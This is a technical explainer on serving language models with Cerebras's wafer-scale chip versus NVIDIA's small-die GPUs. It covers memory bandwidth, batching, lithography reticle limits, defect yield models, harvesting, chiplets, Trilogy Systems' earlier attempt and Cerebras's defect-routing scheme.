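# Wafer-scale and small-die accelerators for serving language models: Cerebras's design, yield and cost

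## What does serving a language model ask of a chip, and what are the two designs?

A wafer-scale processor is a single chip that takes up most of a silicon wafer, the 300 mm disc on which manufacturers ordinarily make many separate chips. Cerebras Systems makes one and now sells it mainly as a fast way to run large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. For most other AI processors, the manufacturer cuts the wafer into smaller pieces, puts separate memory next to them, and wires many of the resulting units together. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, builds its graphics processing units (GPUs) this way.

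Both designs do the same job, called inference or serving, which means running a finished model to answer people's requests. Training is the earlier process that produces the model.

A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer. What people buy as "a chip" is usually a package, which may hold several dies, so a size comparison depends on whether it uses the die or the package. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Cerebras (2026) calls its processor 58 times larger than NVIDIA's B200 chip, but that is the ratio to one die. The B200 package holds two dies with a total of about 1,600 mm² of silicon, and Cerebras's processor has 29 times that area.

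Two kinds of memory matter here, SRAM and DRAM. SRAM sits on the same silicon as the processor and stores each bit in a small circuit of several transistors. It is very fast, but each bit takes up a lot of space and is expensive. DRAM, the ordinary memory of computers, packs bits more tightly and sits on separate dies. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM stacked beside the processor, with a very wide connection to it. A memory's capacity is how many bytes it holds, and its bandwidth is how many bytes it can deliver per second.

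### One request, step by step

When someone pastes a long document into a chatbot and asks for a summary, the software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a huge set of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in layers. Running it means turning each token into a list of numbers, multiplying that list by the weights of the first layer, passing the result to the second layer, and so on to the last.

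The processor starts with the prompt, in a phase called prefill. Because the whole prompt is available from the start, the processor doesn't have to finish one token before starting the next, as Cerebras's chief technology officer points out in the talk *Wafer-Scale AI* (Lie, 2024). It can process thousands of tokens through a layer together, fetching each weight from memory once and using it for all of them. This makes prefill heavy on arithmetic and fairly light on memory traffic.

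During prefill, each layer also computes a "key" and a "value" for every token. These are lists of numbers that the model uses to calculate which earlier parts of the text are relevant to later tokens. The processor stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. Each request has its own cache, which grows with every token.

Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, shows how large the cache can get. It has 80 layers, each of which keeps eight keys and eight values per token, and each key or value is a list of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, that comes to 80 × 16 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about a third of a megabyte per token. For *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, an analysis from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) collected about 432,000 requests from coding agents and found a median input of roughly 96,300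 tokens. An input of that length would need a cache of about 32 GB on Llama 3.1 70B. That is on the high side for a model of 2026, because recent models compress the cache heavily, and coding agents send longer inputs than most users. Still, the cache takes up a lot of memory, and each person using the system adds another one.

After the processor has run the prompt through the model, the last layer gives a score to every possible next token, and the software picks one as the first token of the answer. The next token depends on this one, so the processor has to send the new token through all the layers to get another. This phase, called decode, produces one token at a time. In Lie's example, generating 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes through the model, and each pass reads the model's parameters from memory again.

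A GPU fetches the same weights from HBM for every token, even though it read them a few milliseconds earlier, because it has no room to keep them all on the processor. Arithmetic units can only work on numbers stored nearby, and a GPU has only about 200 MB of memory on the processor itself, according to Cerebras (2024) in the announcement of its inference service. Llama 3.1 70B takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, so by the time the GPU reaches the last layer, it has long since overwritten the first. Moving all 140 GB from HBM to the arithmetic units for every token takes 1.4 TB/s of bandwidth at even ten tokens per second. A chip that keeps the weights in SRAM also reads them for every token, but it reads them from right next to the arithmetic units, at a far higher rate.

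Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights and the model selects a few of them for each token. The processor then has to read only these active weights rather than all of them, though it must still store the rest somewhere. Another technique is speculative decoding, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and checks the guesses in a single pass. When the guesses are good, one reading of the weights produces more than one token.

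Cerebras's rivals agree with this account. NVIDIA calls decode "fundamentally memory subsystem bound" in a July 2026 description of its newest GPU, meaning that memory rather than arithmetic limits its speed. The companies disagree about how to address that limit.

### Many users at once

Decoding for one person wastes most of a GPU's arithmetic capacity because the processor does only one multiplication and one addition with each weight it fetches. If forty people are waiting for answers from the same model, one fetch could serve all forty. Engineers call this batching, and the number of requests served together is the batch size.

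With batching, we have to distinguish per-user speed, the number of tokens per second one person receives, from aggregate throughput, the number the system produces per second for all users together. Users notice per-user speed as they watch an answer appear, while the operator cares a great deal about aggregate throughput because it has to spread the cost of the hardware over all the tokens it sells.

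An example shows how they diverge. A hypothetical chip has 288 GB of memory, which it reads at 7 TB/s in practice. (This is close to Blackwell Ultra, NVIDIA's previous generation, which is listed by NVIDIA at 288 GB and a peak of 8 TB/s.) The chip runs Llama 3.1 70B and takes 20 milliseconds to read the model's 140 GB of weights. Each user has a conversation of about 10,700 tokens, whose KV cache takes up 3.5 GB and adds half a millisecond of reading time. The chip can read the weights once for all users, but it has to read each user's cache separately because every conversation is different. Producing one token for each of B users therefore takes 20 + 0.5 × B milliseconds.

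| Users in the batch | Time per step | Per-user speed | Aggregate throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5 ms | 49 tokens/s | 49 tokens/s |
| 10 | 25 ms | 40 tokens/s | 400 tokens/s |
| 40 | 40 ms | 25 tokens/s | 1,000 tokens/s |

Going from one user to forty multiplies the total output by about twenty and cuts each person's speed roughly in half. This is a good trade for an operator who wants cheap tokens. But the total can never pass 2,000 tokens per second here, because each token still takes half a millisecond of cache reading. The chip runs out of memory long before reaching that limit. The weights take 140 GB, forty caches take another 140 GB, and the 43rd user does not fit. Memory capacity therefore limits throughput, while bandwidth limits the speed of a single answer.

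The example leaves out any delay between chips and the time for arithmetic, which exceeds the reading time once the batch is large enough. But real systems show the same pattern. Lie plotted NVIDIA's published results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a server with eight H100 GPUs, an older generation. As the batch grew from one request to eight, throughput rose and single-user speed fell. The requests were very short (128 tokens in, 20 out), so the exact figures would not apply to long conversations.

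Xie and colleagues compare the choice to that between a bus and a Ferrari. They say buyers favoured the bus for years, which is why Cerebras's speed attracted so little interest. They admit they were sceptics too until about the end of 2025, and changed their minds partly because of what customers were willing to pay. Anthropic offered a fast mode of its model Claude Opus 4.6 at six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed, and in April 2026 the analysts' own firm put 80% of its AI spending into it. That is only one enthusiastic firm, but it shows that some buyers value per-user speed well above its share of the hardware.

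### A whole wafer, or a package of two dies

Cerebras aimed its early machines largely at training and did not design its wafer for serving models. The company was founded in 2016 and delivered its first systems in 2020 and a second generation in 2022, at a time when, as its founders write in the prospectus, "the market wasn't ready." For training, it kept the weights in a separate store outside the wafer and streamed them in as needed. On 27 August 2024, Cerebras opened a service for running models that kept the weights permanently in the wafer's SRAM.

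In January 2026 Cerebras announced a deal worth more than $20 billion under which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, will deploy 750 megawatts of Cerebras's computing equipment. Cerebras listed its shares on Nasdaq in May. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $141.9 million from cloud and other services and $68.9 million from hardware sales, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026).

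Cerebras's current processor, the third-generation WSE-3, sits in a system called the CS-3. In 2026 Cerebras introduced a faster version, the WSE-3T, three of which go into a rack system called the CS-4. The WSE-3 is a 12-by-7 grid of 84 identical dies left joined together, with wires crossing the borders where a saw would normally cut. The dies form a square about 21.5 cm on a side, close to the largest that fits on the wafer. Its 900,000 active cores are very small processors, each with 48 kilobytes of its own SRAM. Together these make up the 44 GB of memory that Cerebras advertises, and the chip uses no HBM.

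The natural comparison at the end of 2026 is NVIDIA's Rubin. NVIDIA said on 1 December that it ships more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, according to the Korean news report *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). Each Rubin package joins two dies and surrounds them with eight stacks of HBM. Each die is about as large as chipmaking equipment can print in a single exposure, which is at most 858 mm². The standard rack connects 72 packages through NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed link.

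The WSE-3 figures in the table come from Lie and from Xie and colleagues. The Rubin figures come from NVIDIA's current specification page for the rack, except the transistor count, which comes from the July description.

| | Cerebras WSE-3 | NVIDIA Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | One piece, 46,225 mm² | Two dies, up to 858 mm² each |
| Transistors | 4 trillion | 336 billion |
| Memory for weights and KV cache | 44 GB SRAM | 288 GB HBM4 |
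| Bandwidth of that memory | 21,000 TB/s (21 PB/s) | 19.2 TB/s |
| Link to other chips | 0.15 TB/s each way | 3 TB/s, both directions added |
| 16-bit arithmetic, dense | 15.6 petaflops | 4 petaflops |

Older material on Rubin, including NVIDIA's own from July, lists 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s of link speed. NVIDIA has since lowered both, as *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported at the end of October. The link speeds are also counted differently. For the previous generation, NVIDIA lists 130 TB/s for a rack of 72 GPUs, or 1.8 TB/s each, which includes both directions, while Xie and colleagues count 0.9 TB/s in one direction. Counted the same way, Rubin's link is about ten times as fast as the wafer's, not twenty.

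Cerebras advertises 125 petaflops for the WSE-3, where a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. Xie and colleagues object that this figure assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. Without that assumption, the figure is 15.6 petaflops. That is still more than one Rubin has, but the WSE-3 uses about 27 times as much silicon. The WSE-3's lead disappears or reverses when a model runs on less precise 4-bit numbers, as Xie and colleagues say most production systems now do. NVIDIA lists 35 petaflops for Rubin's dense 4-bit arithmetic in training, and the WSE-3 has no comparable 4-bit mode in Xie and colleagues' analysis.

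The two designs differ most in memory. A single Rubin package has 6.5 times the wafer's capacity, but the wafer has about 1,100 times the package's bandwidth. The wafer is the size of a dinner plate, so a fairer comparison matches it with about 27 Rubin packages, which contain as much processor silicon as one WSE-3. Together, those packages would have about 520 TB/s of bandwidth and 7.8 TB of memory. This reduces the wafer's bandwidth advantage to about 40 times and increases the GPUs' capacity advantage to nearly 180 times.

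The bandwidth lead has also shrunk. In 2024 Cerebras put the WSE-3's bandwidth at 7,000 times an H100's, and in its 2026 prospectus at 2,625 times a B200's. The WSE-3 hadn't changed, but HBM had become faster.

Whether the wafer is a good trade depends on factors that a specification sheet doesn't show. One is yield, the share of manufactured chips that a company can sell. Every wafer has flaws, and a company that sells the wafer whole cannot throw out the bad dies. Another is memory, because the wafer's 44 GB has to hold both weights and caches. Llama 3.1 70B alone, no longer a large model, needs four wafers at 16-bit precision. A model spread over several wafers relies on the interconnect between them, where Cerebras is far weaker than NVIDIA. All of these factors affect cost. If a system answers each person very quickly but serves fewer people at a time, its operator has to charge more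 per token or find another way to keep the wafer busy.

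## Why are chips normally kept small?

Chipmakers keep chips small for two reasons. The machine that prints the circuits can cover at most 858 mm² of the wafer at a time. Larger chips are also more likely to contain a flaw that can ruin them, which makes chips steadily more expensive as their size increases.

### Where 858 mm² comes from

Manufacturers build a chip's circuits in many layers and print each layer's pattern with light, a process called lithography. A plate called a mask, or reticle, carries the pattern at several times its final size. Optics project a smaller image of it onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The machine then shifts the wafer and prints the same pattern beside the first copy, repeating this until the wafer is full.

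Manufacturers used to expose the whole wafer at once. This required a mask with every detail at its final size, and such masks became very hard to make as circuits shrank. An enlarged mask is easier to draw accurately, but its image covers less of the wafer, so the wafer has to be exposed one section at a time. By the late 1980s, this method had almost entirely replaced whole-wafer exposure for advanced chips, and it limited the size of a pattern to the area of a single exposure.

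The standard mask is six inches square, of which 104 by 132 mm is usable. The optics shrink the pattern by a factor of four in each direction, to 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². NVIDIA's H100, at 814 mm², takes up 95% of that.

The newest lithography machines print a smaller area in each exposure. These machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, are called High-NA because they have a higher numerical aperture, meaning they collect light over a wider range of angles, which lets them print finer detail. To make this work, ASML and its optics supplier Zeiss doubled how much the machine shrinks the mask's pattern in one direction, as van Gerven (2024) explains in *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks*. The same mask now covers only 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 mm², which is too small for an H100.

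One way around this is stitching, or printing a die in two exposures that meet at a seam. *High NA EUV stitching* (2024) reports that several groups have printed lines that continue across the seam. Intel and ASML say stitching carries no penalty. In 2025, SemiAnalysis was less sure that chip designers would accept a stitched die, and expected at least some restrictions on what they could draw near the seam.

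The alternative is a bigger mask. In September 2026, ASML and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Cerebras's and NVIDIA's chips, announced a plan for 12-inch masks, with a pilot line by 2031 and readiness for production by 2033 (ASML, 2026). TechSpot reported the same month that TSMC doesn't expect to use High-NA lithography in volume until 2030, so the 858 mm² limit still applies to AI processors.

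The reticle limit caps the area of a single exposure, but a chip can span several exposures. Cerebras's wafer joins 84 dies of about 550 mm² each, well inside the limit. Manufacturing flaws are harder to work around than the reticle limit.

### How yield falls with area

A defect is a flaw that breaks a circuit, such as a speck of dust that cuts a wire. The defect density, D, is the average number of defects per unit of area. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) uses 0.001 per mm² for TSMC's 5 nm process, which TSMC uses to make the WSE-3. This equals 0.1 per cm², the unit the industry usually uses.

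The simplest yield formula takes only a few steps to derive. Imagine dividing a die of area A into n tiny squares, each too small to hold more than one defect. The die has A × D defects on average, so each square has a defect with probability AD/n. If defects fall independently of one another, the chance that all n squares are clean is (1 − AD/n)ⁿ. As the squares shrink and n grows, this approaches

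Y = e^(−AD)

The Poisson yield is the share of dies with no defects, before any harvesting. A 100 mm² die has 0.1 defects on average, which gives a yield of 90%. An 814 mm² die averages 0.814 defects, which lowers the yield to 44%. Cerebras's 46,225 mm² chip averages about 46 defects, so the chance of a flawless one is e^(−46), or roughly one in 10²⁰. Cerebras therefore has to sell chips that contain defects.

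Yield falls exponentially with die area because each additional 100 mm² must also be free of defects, which multiplies the yield by about 0.9. The buyer also pays for the defective dies, so at these yields a defect-free square millimetre costs about twice as much on an 814 mm² die as on a 100 mm² one. Large rectangles also fit badly on a round wafer. Cerebras counts 72 H100-sized dies on a wafer, which leaves about a sixth of the silicon unused in the gaps and around the rim.

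### Why real yields are better than Poisson

The Poisson formula underestimates the yield of large chips because defects cluster, and a second defect on a die that is already ruined does no further harm. A scratch, for instance, can damage a few neighbouring dies and miss all the others. Murphy noticed the underestimate in 1964, according to Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan in *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture*. In *Design Verification & Testing*, lecture notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, a wafer of 22 dies has 12 good ones when the defects are scattered and 17 when they cluster.

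The effect can be large. Suppose half of the 814 mm² dies come from regions with no defects and the other half from regions with twice the average defect density. The average is still 0.814 defects per die. All of the first half and 20% of the second half work, so the yield is 60%, compared with 44% if the density were uniform.

Real wafers vary more gradually than that, so yield models average e^(−AD) over a whole range of densities. Murphy assumed a triangular distribution, with densities near the average most common and none above twice the average. The result is

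Y = ((1 − e^(−AD)) / AD)²

The negative binomial model has an extra parameter, α, that a factory can fit to its own data:

Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α)

A small α means that defects cluster strongly, and as α grows, the formula approaches the Poisson formula. Bogdanov and colleagues give a typical range for α of about 0.3 to 7. The table uses 0.001 defects per mm² throughout.

| Die area | Poisson | Murphy | Negative binomial, α = 2 |
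|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm² | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| 407 mm² | 67% | 67% | 69% |
| 814 mm² | 44% | 47% | 51% |

The choice of yield model barely matters for small dies, but for an 814 mm² die, the negative binomial yield runs from 46% to 67% across the typical range of α, the clustering parameter. Any single yield figure for a large chip therefore depends on how much defects are assumed to cluster.

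The table leaves out the whole wafer because this version of the negative binomial model assumes that clusters of defects are larger than chips. Clustering raises yield by concentrating defects in some dies and leaving others intact, which cannot happen when one chip covers the whole wafer.

### What defect densities do factories reach?

Cerebras's figure looks realistic, though perhaps slightly old. Cutress (2020) reported in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* that TSMC's 5 nm process already had 0.10 to 0.11 defects per cm² in August 2020, and TSMC expected to go below 0.10 within months. The figure for a wafer made today is probably lower.

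Few absolute defect densities are available for newer processes. When TSMC presented its 2 nm process in April 2025, it showed the defect density only relative to that of older processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. Sell, an Intel vice president, put the defect density of Intel's competing 18A process below 0.40 per cm² in September 2024, in *Continued Momentum for Intel 18A*. By July 2026 the research firm BlueFin estimated that 18A had reached the lower end of the 0.1 to 0.2 range typical of mature processes, TechSpot reported. Tom's Hardware cautions in *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* that comparisons over long periods are also less reliable, because better inspection equipment changes what a company counts as a defect.

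The difference between 0.4 and 0.1 defects per cm² matters far more to a large chip than to a small one. At 0.4, the Poisson yield is 67% for a 100 mm² die, which a manufacturer could accept, but only 4% for an 814 mm² die. A new process can therefore be good enough for phone processors, which were the first products on TSMC's 5 nm process, well before it is good enough for a big GPU.

### Selling chips with broken parts

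A GPU consists mostly of many copies of the same block, so a chip with a few dead blocks still works. Manufacturers can switch off the bad parts and sell the chip, which is called harvesting. Without harvesting, large GPUs would be very expensive to make at a 44% yield. Intel harvested its two-core processor, the Core Duo, in 2006. When one core was faulty, Intel disabled it and sold the chip as a Core Solo.

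NVIDIA sells even its best data-centre chips with some core blocks switched off. The H100 has 144 of these blocks, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors, and 132 are switched on in the product customers buy. Up to twelve can be defective and the chip will still meet its specification.

At Cerebras's defect density, the 72 H100-sized dies on a wafer have about 59 defects in total. If these fall at random, about 32 dies have none, 26 have one and 14 have two or more. Harvesting can save nearly all of the 40 damaged dies if the defects are in the core blocks. Twelve spares are far more than needed for random defects, since the chance of more than twelve defects on one die is below one in a hundred billion. The extra spares probably cover clustered defects, and blocks that work but run too slowly or draw too much power.

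The number of spares therefore has little effect on yield. What matters is how much of the die has no backup, because a single defect there still kills the chip. If that area is U, the yield after harvesting is roughly

Y ≈ e^(−UD)

Cerebras estimates that caches, memory controllers and internal wiring take up perhaps as much as half of such a chip, although designers can build spare parts into these too. If none of that half were repairable, 67% of H100-sized dies would be usable. That rises to 82% if a quarter of the die is unrepairable, and 92% if a tenth is. People outside NVIDIA can only guess where the H100 falls in this range.

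Xie and colleagues write that dense processors near the reticle limit typically have sort yields "well below 50%". Sort is the electrical test of each die while it is still part of the wafer. They don't specify whether they count dies before or after harvesting, but they probably mean before, because they cite the figure to explain why a chip needs redundancy. A yield that low is plausible before harvesting, since the Poisson yield is 44% at 0.1 defects per cm² and about 30% at 0.15. It is much harder to reconcile with the numbers above if it is the yield after harvesting. Even if half the die were unrepairable, a yield of 40% would require about 0.23 defects per cm², more than twice Cerebras's figure, or heavy losses from something other than defects.

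### Testing small dies before joining them

Another way to limit losses from defects is to make several small dies, called chiplets, and connect them in one package. Splitting a design doesn't improve the overall yield by itself. An 814 mm² die has a Poisson yield of 44%. Each of two 407 mm² halves has a yield of 67%, but if the manufacturer joined them without testing them first, both would work only 44% of the time, the same as the single die.

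The gain comes from testing the halves before joining them. If the manufacturer joins only good halves, it can use 67% of the silicon, because a defect wastes 407 mm² instead of 814 mm². With eight dies of about 102 mm² each, it can use 90%. Engineers call a die that has passed such a test a known good die. Joining dies also lets a product exceed the reticle limit, since the package can hold more silicon than one exposure can print.

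The test has to be accurate, though. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026), a cost model for chiplets, accounts for bad dies that pass the test. If the test catches 95% of bad dies, and 334 of a thousand 407 mm² dies are bad, about 17 bad dies pass along with the 666 good ones. Then 2.5% of the dies that pass are faulty. At that rate, about 5% of two-die packages would contain at least one bad die, rising to 22% for ten-die packages.

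The manufacturer also has to join the dies. It usually mounts them on an interposer, a thin layer of fine wiring that connects neighbouring dies, and mounts the interposer on a base called the substrate. The interposer can have flaws, and either bonding step can fail. For a chip with one die, *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) multiplies the yields of the successive steps. This doesn't work for a chip with several dies, in part because a late failure can destroy good parts that the manufacturer has already paid for. If the assembly of an NVIDIA Rubin package fails beyond repair, the manufacturer may lose two large processor dies and eight stacks of HBM.

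So far TSMC has kept such losses low. *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026) reports a yield above 98% for TSMC's largest interposer packages, which cover 5.5 times the reticle limit, or about 4,700 mm². By August some products had reached 99%, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). For a package with ten parts, a 98% yield means each part attaches correctly about 99.8% of the time. The yields are TSMC's own figures for a service it sells, but they are well above the roughly 90% that Chang and Chao give for Intel's rival technology, EMIB-T.

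The links between dies also take up silicon. Inside a die, a signal travels along a short, thin wire. To reach another die, it needs a transmitter, a connection through the package and a receiver, which use area and power. These circuits generally sit along the die's edge, which must also fit the connections to memory and to the outside world. *ChipletPart* (2025), a method for deciding how to divide a design, weighs this overhead against the better yield of smaller dies and also limits how far apart connected dies can be.

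A rough calculation shows how the overhead can cancel the gain. A square of 814 mm² is cut into equal pieces, and a strip on both sides of every cut, assumed to be 1 mm deep, is reserved for the links. The table shows how much of the silicon is in a working die and outside the strips, first without harvesting and then with harvesting that protects three quarters of each die. It does not subtract packaging losses or the small area of the disabled blocks.

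| Number of dies | No harvesting | With harvesting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 82% |
| 2 | 62% | 84% |
| 8 | 66% | 72% |

Without harvesting, the smaller the dies, the better. With harvesting, two dies are only slightly better than one, and a 2% packaging loss would erase most of that advantage. Eight small dies are clearly worse. Yield alone is therefore a weak reason to use chiplets for a GPU, which is easy to harvest. The stronger reason is that a designer can exceed the 858 mm² reticle limit by combining several dies of that size in one package.

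## How does Cerebras get a usable chip from almost every wafer, and what does that cost?

The other way past the reticle limit is to leave the dies joined on the wafer. Engineers call this wafer-scale integration and have tried it since the 1960s. Cerebras' *What is wafer-scale integration?* lists Texas Instruments and ITT among the companies that failed at it in the 1970s and 1980s. According to The Economist, earlier attempts failed either because the technology didn't work or because the result couldn't compete with newer versions of ordinary chips. Anamartic, which made memory from stacked wafers, closed in 1992 because it couldn't get enough silicon, according to doc.surf's *wafer scale integration*, a copy of Wikipedia's article.

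In *The trials of wafer-scale integration* (1984), McDonald, Rogers and colleagues named heat removal, signal quality and the need for "discretionary wiring" as the main problems. Discretionary wiring means testing the circuits on a wafer and then designing wiring that connects only the good ones. Each wafer has different faults, so each needs its own wiring pattern.

### Trilogy Systems

The best-known attempt came from Gene Amdahl, the chief architect of IBM's System/360 mainframes. His company, Trilogy Systems, raised $230 million before it had developed a product, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Gene M. Amdahl*. It planned a chip 6 cm on a side, which would nearly fill the 90 mm wafers of the time. The Chip Letter's *Wafer Scale* reports that each chip was to contain about two thirds of the logic of a 120-chip IBM module, and that Trilogy's engineers expected 300 to 400 defects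 per chip.

To survive these defects, Trilogy put three copies of each logic gate on the chip. Amdahl explains in an interview in *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law* (Amdahl and Anderson, 2007) that engineers could test every copy and disconnect one or even two of them. A gate then failed only if all three were bad. A Trilogy patent that The Chip Letter quotes describes a different method, which uses the majority output of the three copies.

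Suppose the chip had 30,000 gates in three copies each, and 350 defects each ruined one copy at random. Disconnecting bad copies could have worked on almost every chip, because the chance that at least one gate lost all three copies would be about 0.2%. Voting alone would have failed on about 75% of chips, because it fails if any gate loses two copies.

Amdahl attributed Trilogy's failure to construction delays, an etching problem and a shortage of money, rather than to defects. The company built its own factory because some manufacturing steps weren't standard, and heavy rain delayed the construction. Etching fluid then leaked through the layers of wiring. Amdahl estimated that two more rounds of testing and new masks would fix this in about 24 months, but the company had only enough money to last about that long, which would have left none to bring the chip to market. Trilogy gave up and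 bought Elxsi, an existing computer maker, in 1985.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Cerebras’s Giant Chip Will Smash Deep Learning’s Speed Barrier*, Cerebras's founders say comparisons with Trilogy are out of date, since its wafers were a tenth the size of today's and the features on them 30 times as large. The article adds that Trilogy had no way to handle manufacturing errors, but by Amdahl's account it did, using two spare gates for every working one. Trilogy also used bipolar transistors, which were fast but used a lot of power. Sachs (2008), in *Major Technology Misses of the 80’s and 90’s*, puts their defect density at four times that of CMOS, the type that then took over the industry.

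Amdahl later said he would have started by offering a semiconductor company enough money to work out the unusual manufacturing steps. Cerebras does roughly this, since TSMC makes its wafers.

### One pattern, printed 84 times

The wafer holds 84 identical dies, which engineers call fields. The wires between the fields cross the scribe lines, the narrow strips that designers normally leave empty so that a saw can cut the dies apart.

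These wires join the fields into one network. Cerebras said at Hot Chips, a chip-design conference, in 2019 that the connections between dies match those between cores inside a die, according to AnandTech's *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs*. A program can therefore treat the wafer as one large grid of cores.

Two exposures never line up perfectly, which would be a serious problem for the finest wires. *Cerebras AI Wafer* (2026), a post on a personal blog, says the exposure fields connect only through the upper metal layers, where alignment can be less precise. It also says each field has its own clock, and so compares the wafer to many chips in one package. A blog is weak evidence for a manufacturing detail, but one would expect these connections to be in the upper layers because the wiring there is coarser.

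All the fields have to be identical for this to work. Xie and colleagues explain that each field's east edge has to meet its neighbour's west edge with the wires in matching positions. Keeping the fields identical also makes it hard to give the wafer fast links to the outside.

### How the network gets around a dead core

Each core takes up about 0.05 mm², roughly 1% of the area of one of the H100's core blocks. Its router connects it to the cores above, below, left and right. If one core fails, the others still work, but the grid has a hole. Software for the wafer is simpler and runs more efficiently on a complete rectangle, so Cerebras repairs the grid.

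A crude repair is to stop using the whole row or column that contains a dead core. The Cerebras patent *Processor element redundancy for accelerated deep learning* (Lie, James and colleagues, 2022) shows this on a grid of 7 rows and 9 columns with two dead cores. Removing one row and one column leaves 6 rows of 8, or 48 of the original 63 cores, so 13 healthy cores are lost along with the two dead ones.

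Extra wires make the repair less wasteful. In the patent, each core has six additional links: four to its diagonal neighbours, one to the core two places up, and one to the core two places down. When a core dies, a two-place link bypasses it and closes the gap in the column. The cores on one side of the gap are then offset by one row from the next column, and the diagonal links reconnect them.

Every column must still end up the same length, so software marks one healthy core as defective in each column that has no dead one. In the small example, each of the nine columns loses one core, which leaves 6 rows of 9, or 54 cores instead of 48. The extra links needn't slow anything down, because the patent allows a design in which they take one clock cycle, the same as the ordinary links.

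After manufacture, a test maps the faulty cores and software calculates the best usable grid. The result goes into small registers that control switches at each core, and the machine loads these settings when it starts, so the finished wafer needs no physical work. An operator can repeat the test in the data centre and change the settings if more cores have failed. Fricker's slides for *Building a Wafer Scale Chip* list "in system hardware repairs" as a bonus of having many small cores.

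### Does a wafer lose 164 times less silicon than GPUs?

In January 2025 Cerebras compared its wafer with a wafer of H100-sized GPUs. It assumed that both had 0.001 defects per mm² and that each defect disabled one core on the WSE-3 or one core block on a GPU.

| | 72 GPU dies | WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 58,608 mm² | 46,225 mm² |
| Expected defects | 59 | 46 |
| Silicon lost per defect | 6.2 mm² | 0.05 mm² |
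| Total lost to defects | 361 mm² | 2.2 mm² |

Cerebras claims that the GPUs lose 164 times as much silicon, which is 361 divided by 2.2. A Cerebras white paper (2025) makes a rounder claim of "more than 100x higher fault tolerance".

The calculation gets 6.2 mm² by dividing the H100's 814 mm² by the 132 blocks that NVIDIA switches on, but it divides the wafer's area by all 970,000 physical cores. Using all 144 physical blocks on the H100 gives 5.7 mm² and lowers the ratio to about 150. Part of that ratio arises because the GPU wafer has 27% more silicon that defects can hit. Per square millimetre of silicon, the ratio is about 119, which is the size of a GPU block relative to a Cerebras core.

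The blocks are also smaller than the calculation assumes, because they don't fill the whole GPU. If they fill only half of it, the ratio falls to about 59. But defects in the other half could then ruin whole dies, and the GPUs would lose far more than 361 mm².

More seriously, the comparison counts only silicon hit by defects. It leaves out the healthy cores that Cerebras and NVIDIA switch off, which customers can't use either. The WSE-3 has about 970,000 cores, of which 900,000 are active. The 70,000 unused cores take up about 3,300 mm², 1,500 times the 2.2 mm² in the table. On the GPU wafer, switching off 12 of 144 blocks on every die disables about 4,900 mm² if the blocks fill the die, or 2,400 mm² if they fill half of it. By this measure, the two designs lose similar amounts of silicon, and the WSE-3 may lose more.

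Cerebras's claim about total area is much more modest and better supported. The company says it enables 93% of its silicon, a higher share than the leading GPU. In the H100, 92% of the blocks are active.

### Why are 70,000 cores switched off?

Cerebras says it disables part of the wafer "to manage yield", but 46 defects would ruin only 46 cores. It disables more than that partly because the remaining cores must form a complete rectangle, so each field loses whole rows' worth of cores.

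The size of this effect depends on the grid. In *Cerebras WSE-3*, Lal simulates the wafer with 68 columns and 170 rows of cores in each field, including 12 spare rows. These numbers reproduce the published totals, and Lal seems to have chosen them for that reason, so the real grid may differ. One spare row takes up 68 cores per field, or 0.6% of the wafer.

A 550 mm² field has about 0.55 defects on average. One spare row is enough unless two defects land in the same column of the same field. With 68 columns and 84 fields, about 83% of wafers would avoid this. With two spare rows, more than 99% of wafers would be repairable, as long as defects fall at random. Two rows take up 1.2% of the cores.

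The same calculation shows why Cerebras needs small cores. If its cores were as large as the H100's blocks, a field would hold only about 100 of them, perhaps ten by ten. A spare row would take up 10% of the wafer instead of 0.6%. It would also rescue only about 30% of wafers, because with only ten columns, two defects would fall in the same column much more often.

Cerebras's first wafer had a reserve close to the 1.2% in this calculation. WikiChip's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* puts the spare cores at 1% to 1.5%, and AIwire (2019) reports 1.5% of the die for spare cores and links together. The match may be partly coincidence, since the first wafer had fewer and larger cores. WikiChip also notes that spare cores stay off even where there are no defects to repair. This explains why every wafer has the same number of active cores, but not why the unused share has since risen to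 7%.

Mounting screws could account for some of the increase. Lie and colleagues describe screws that pass through the wafer where the corners of four fields meet. Each screw destroys at least one core in each of the four fields. In their example, each field has three spare rows, two of which contain the screw holes. On Lal's grid, three rows would be 1.8% of the cores.

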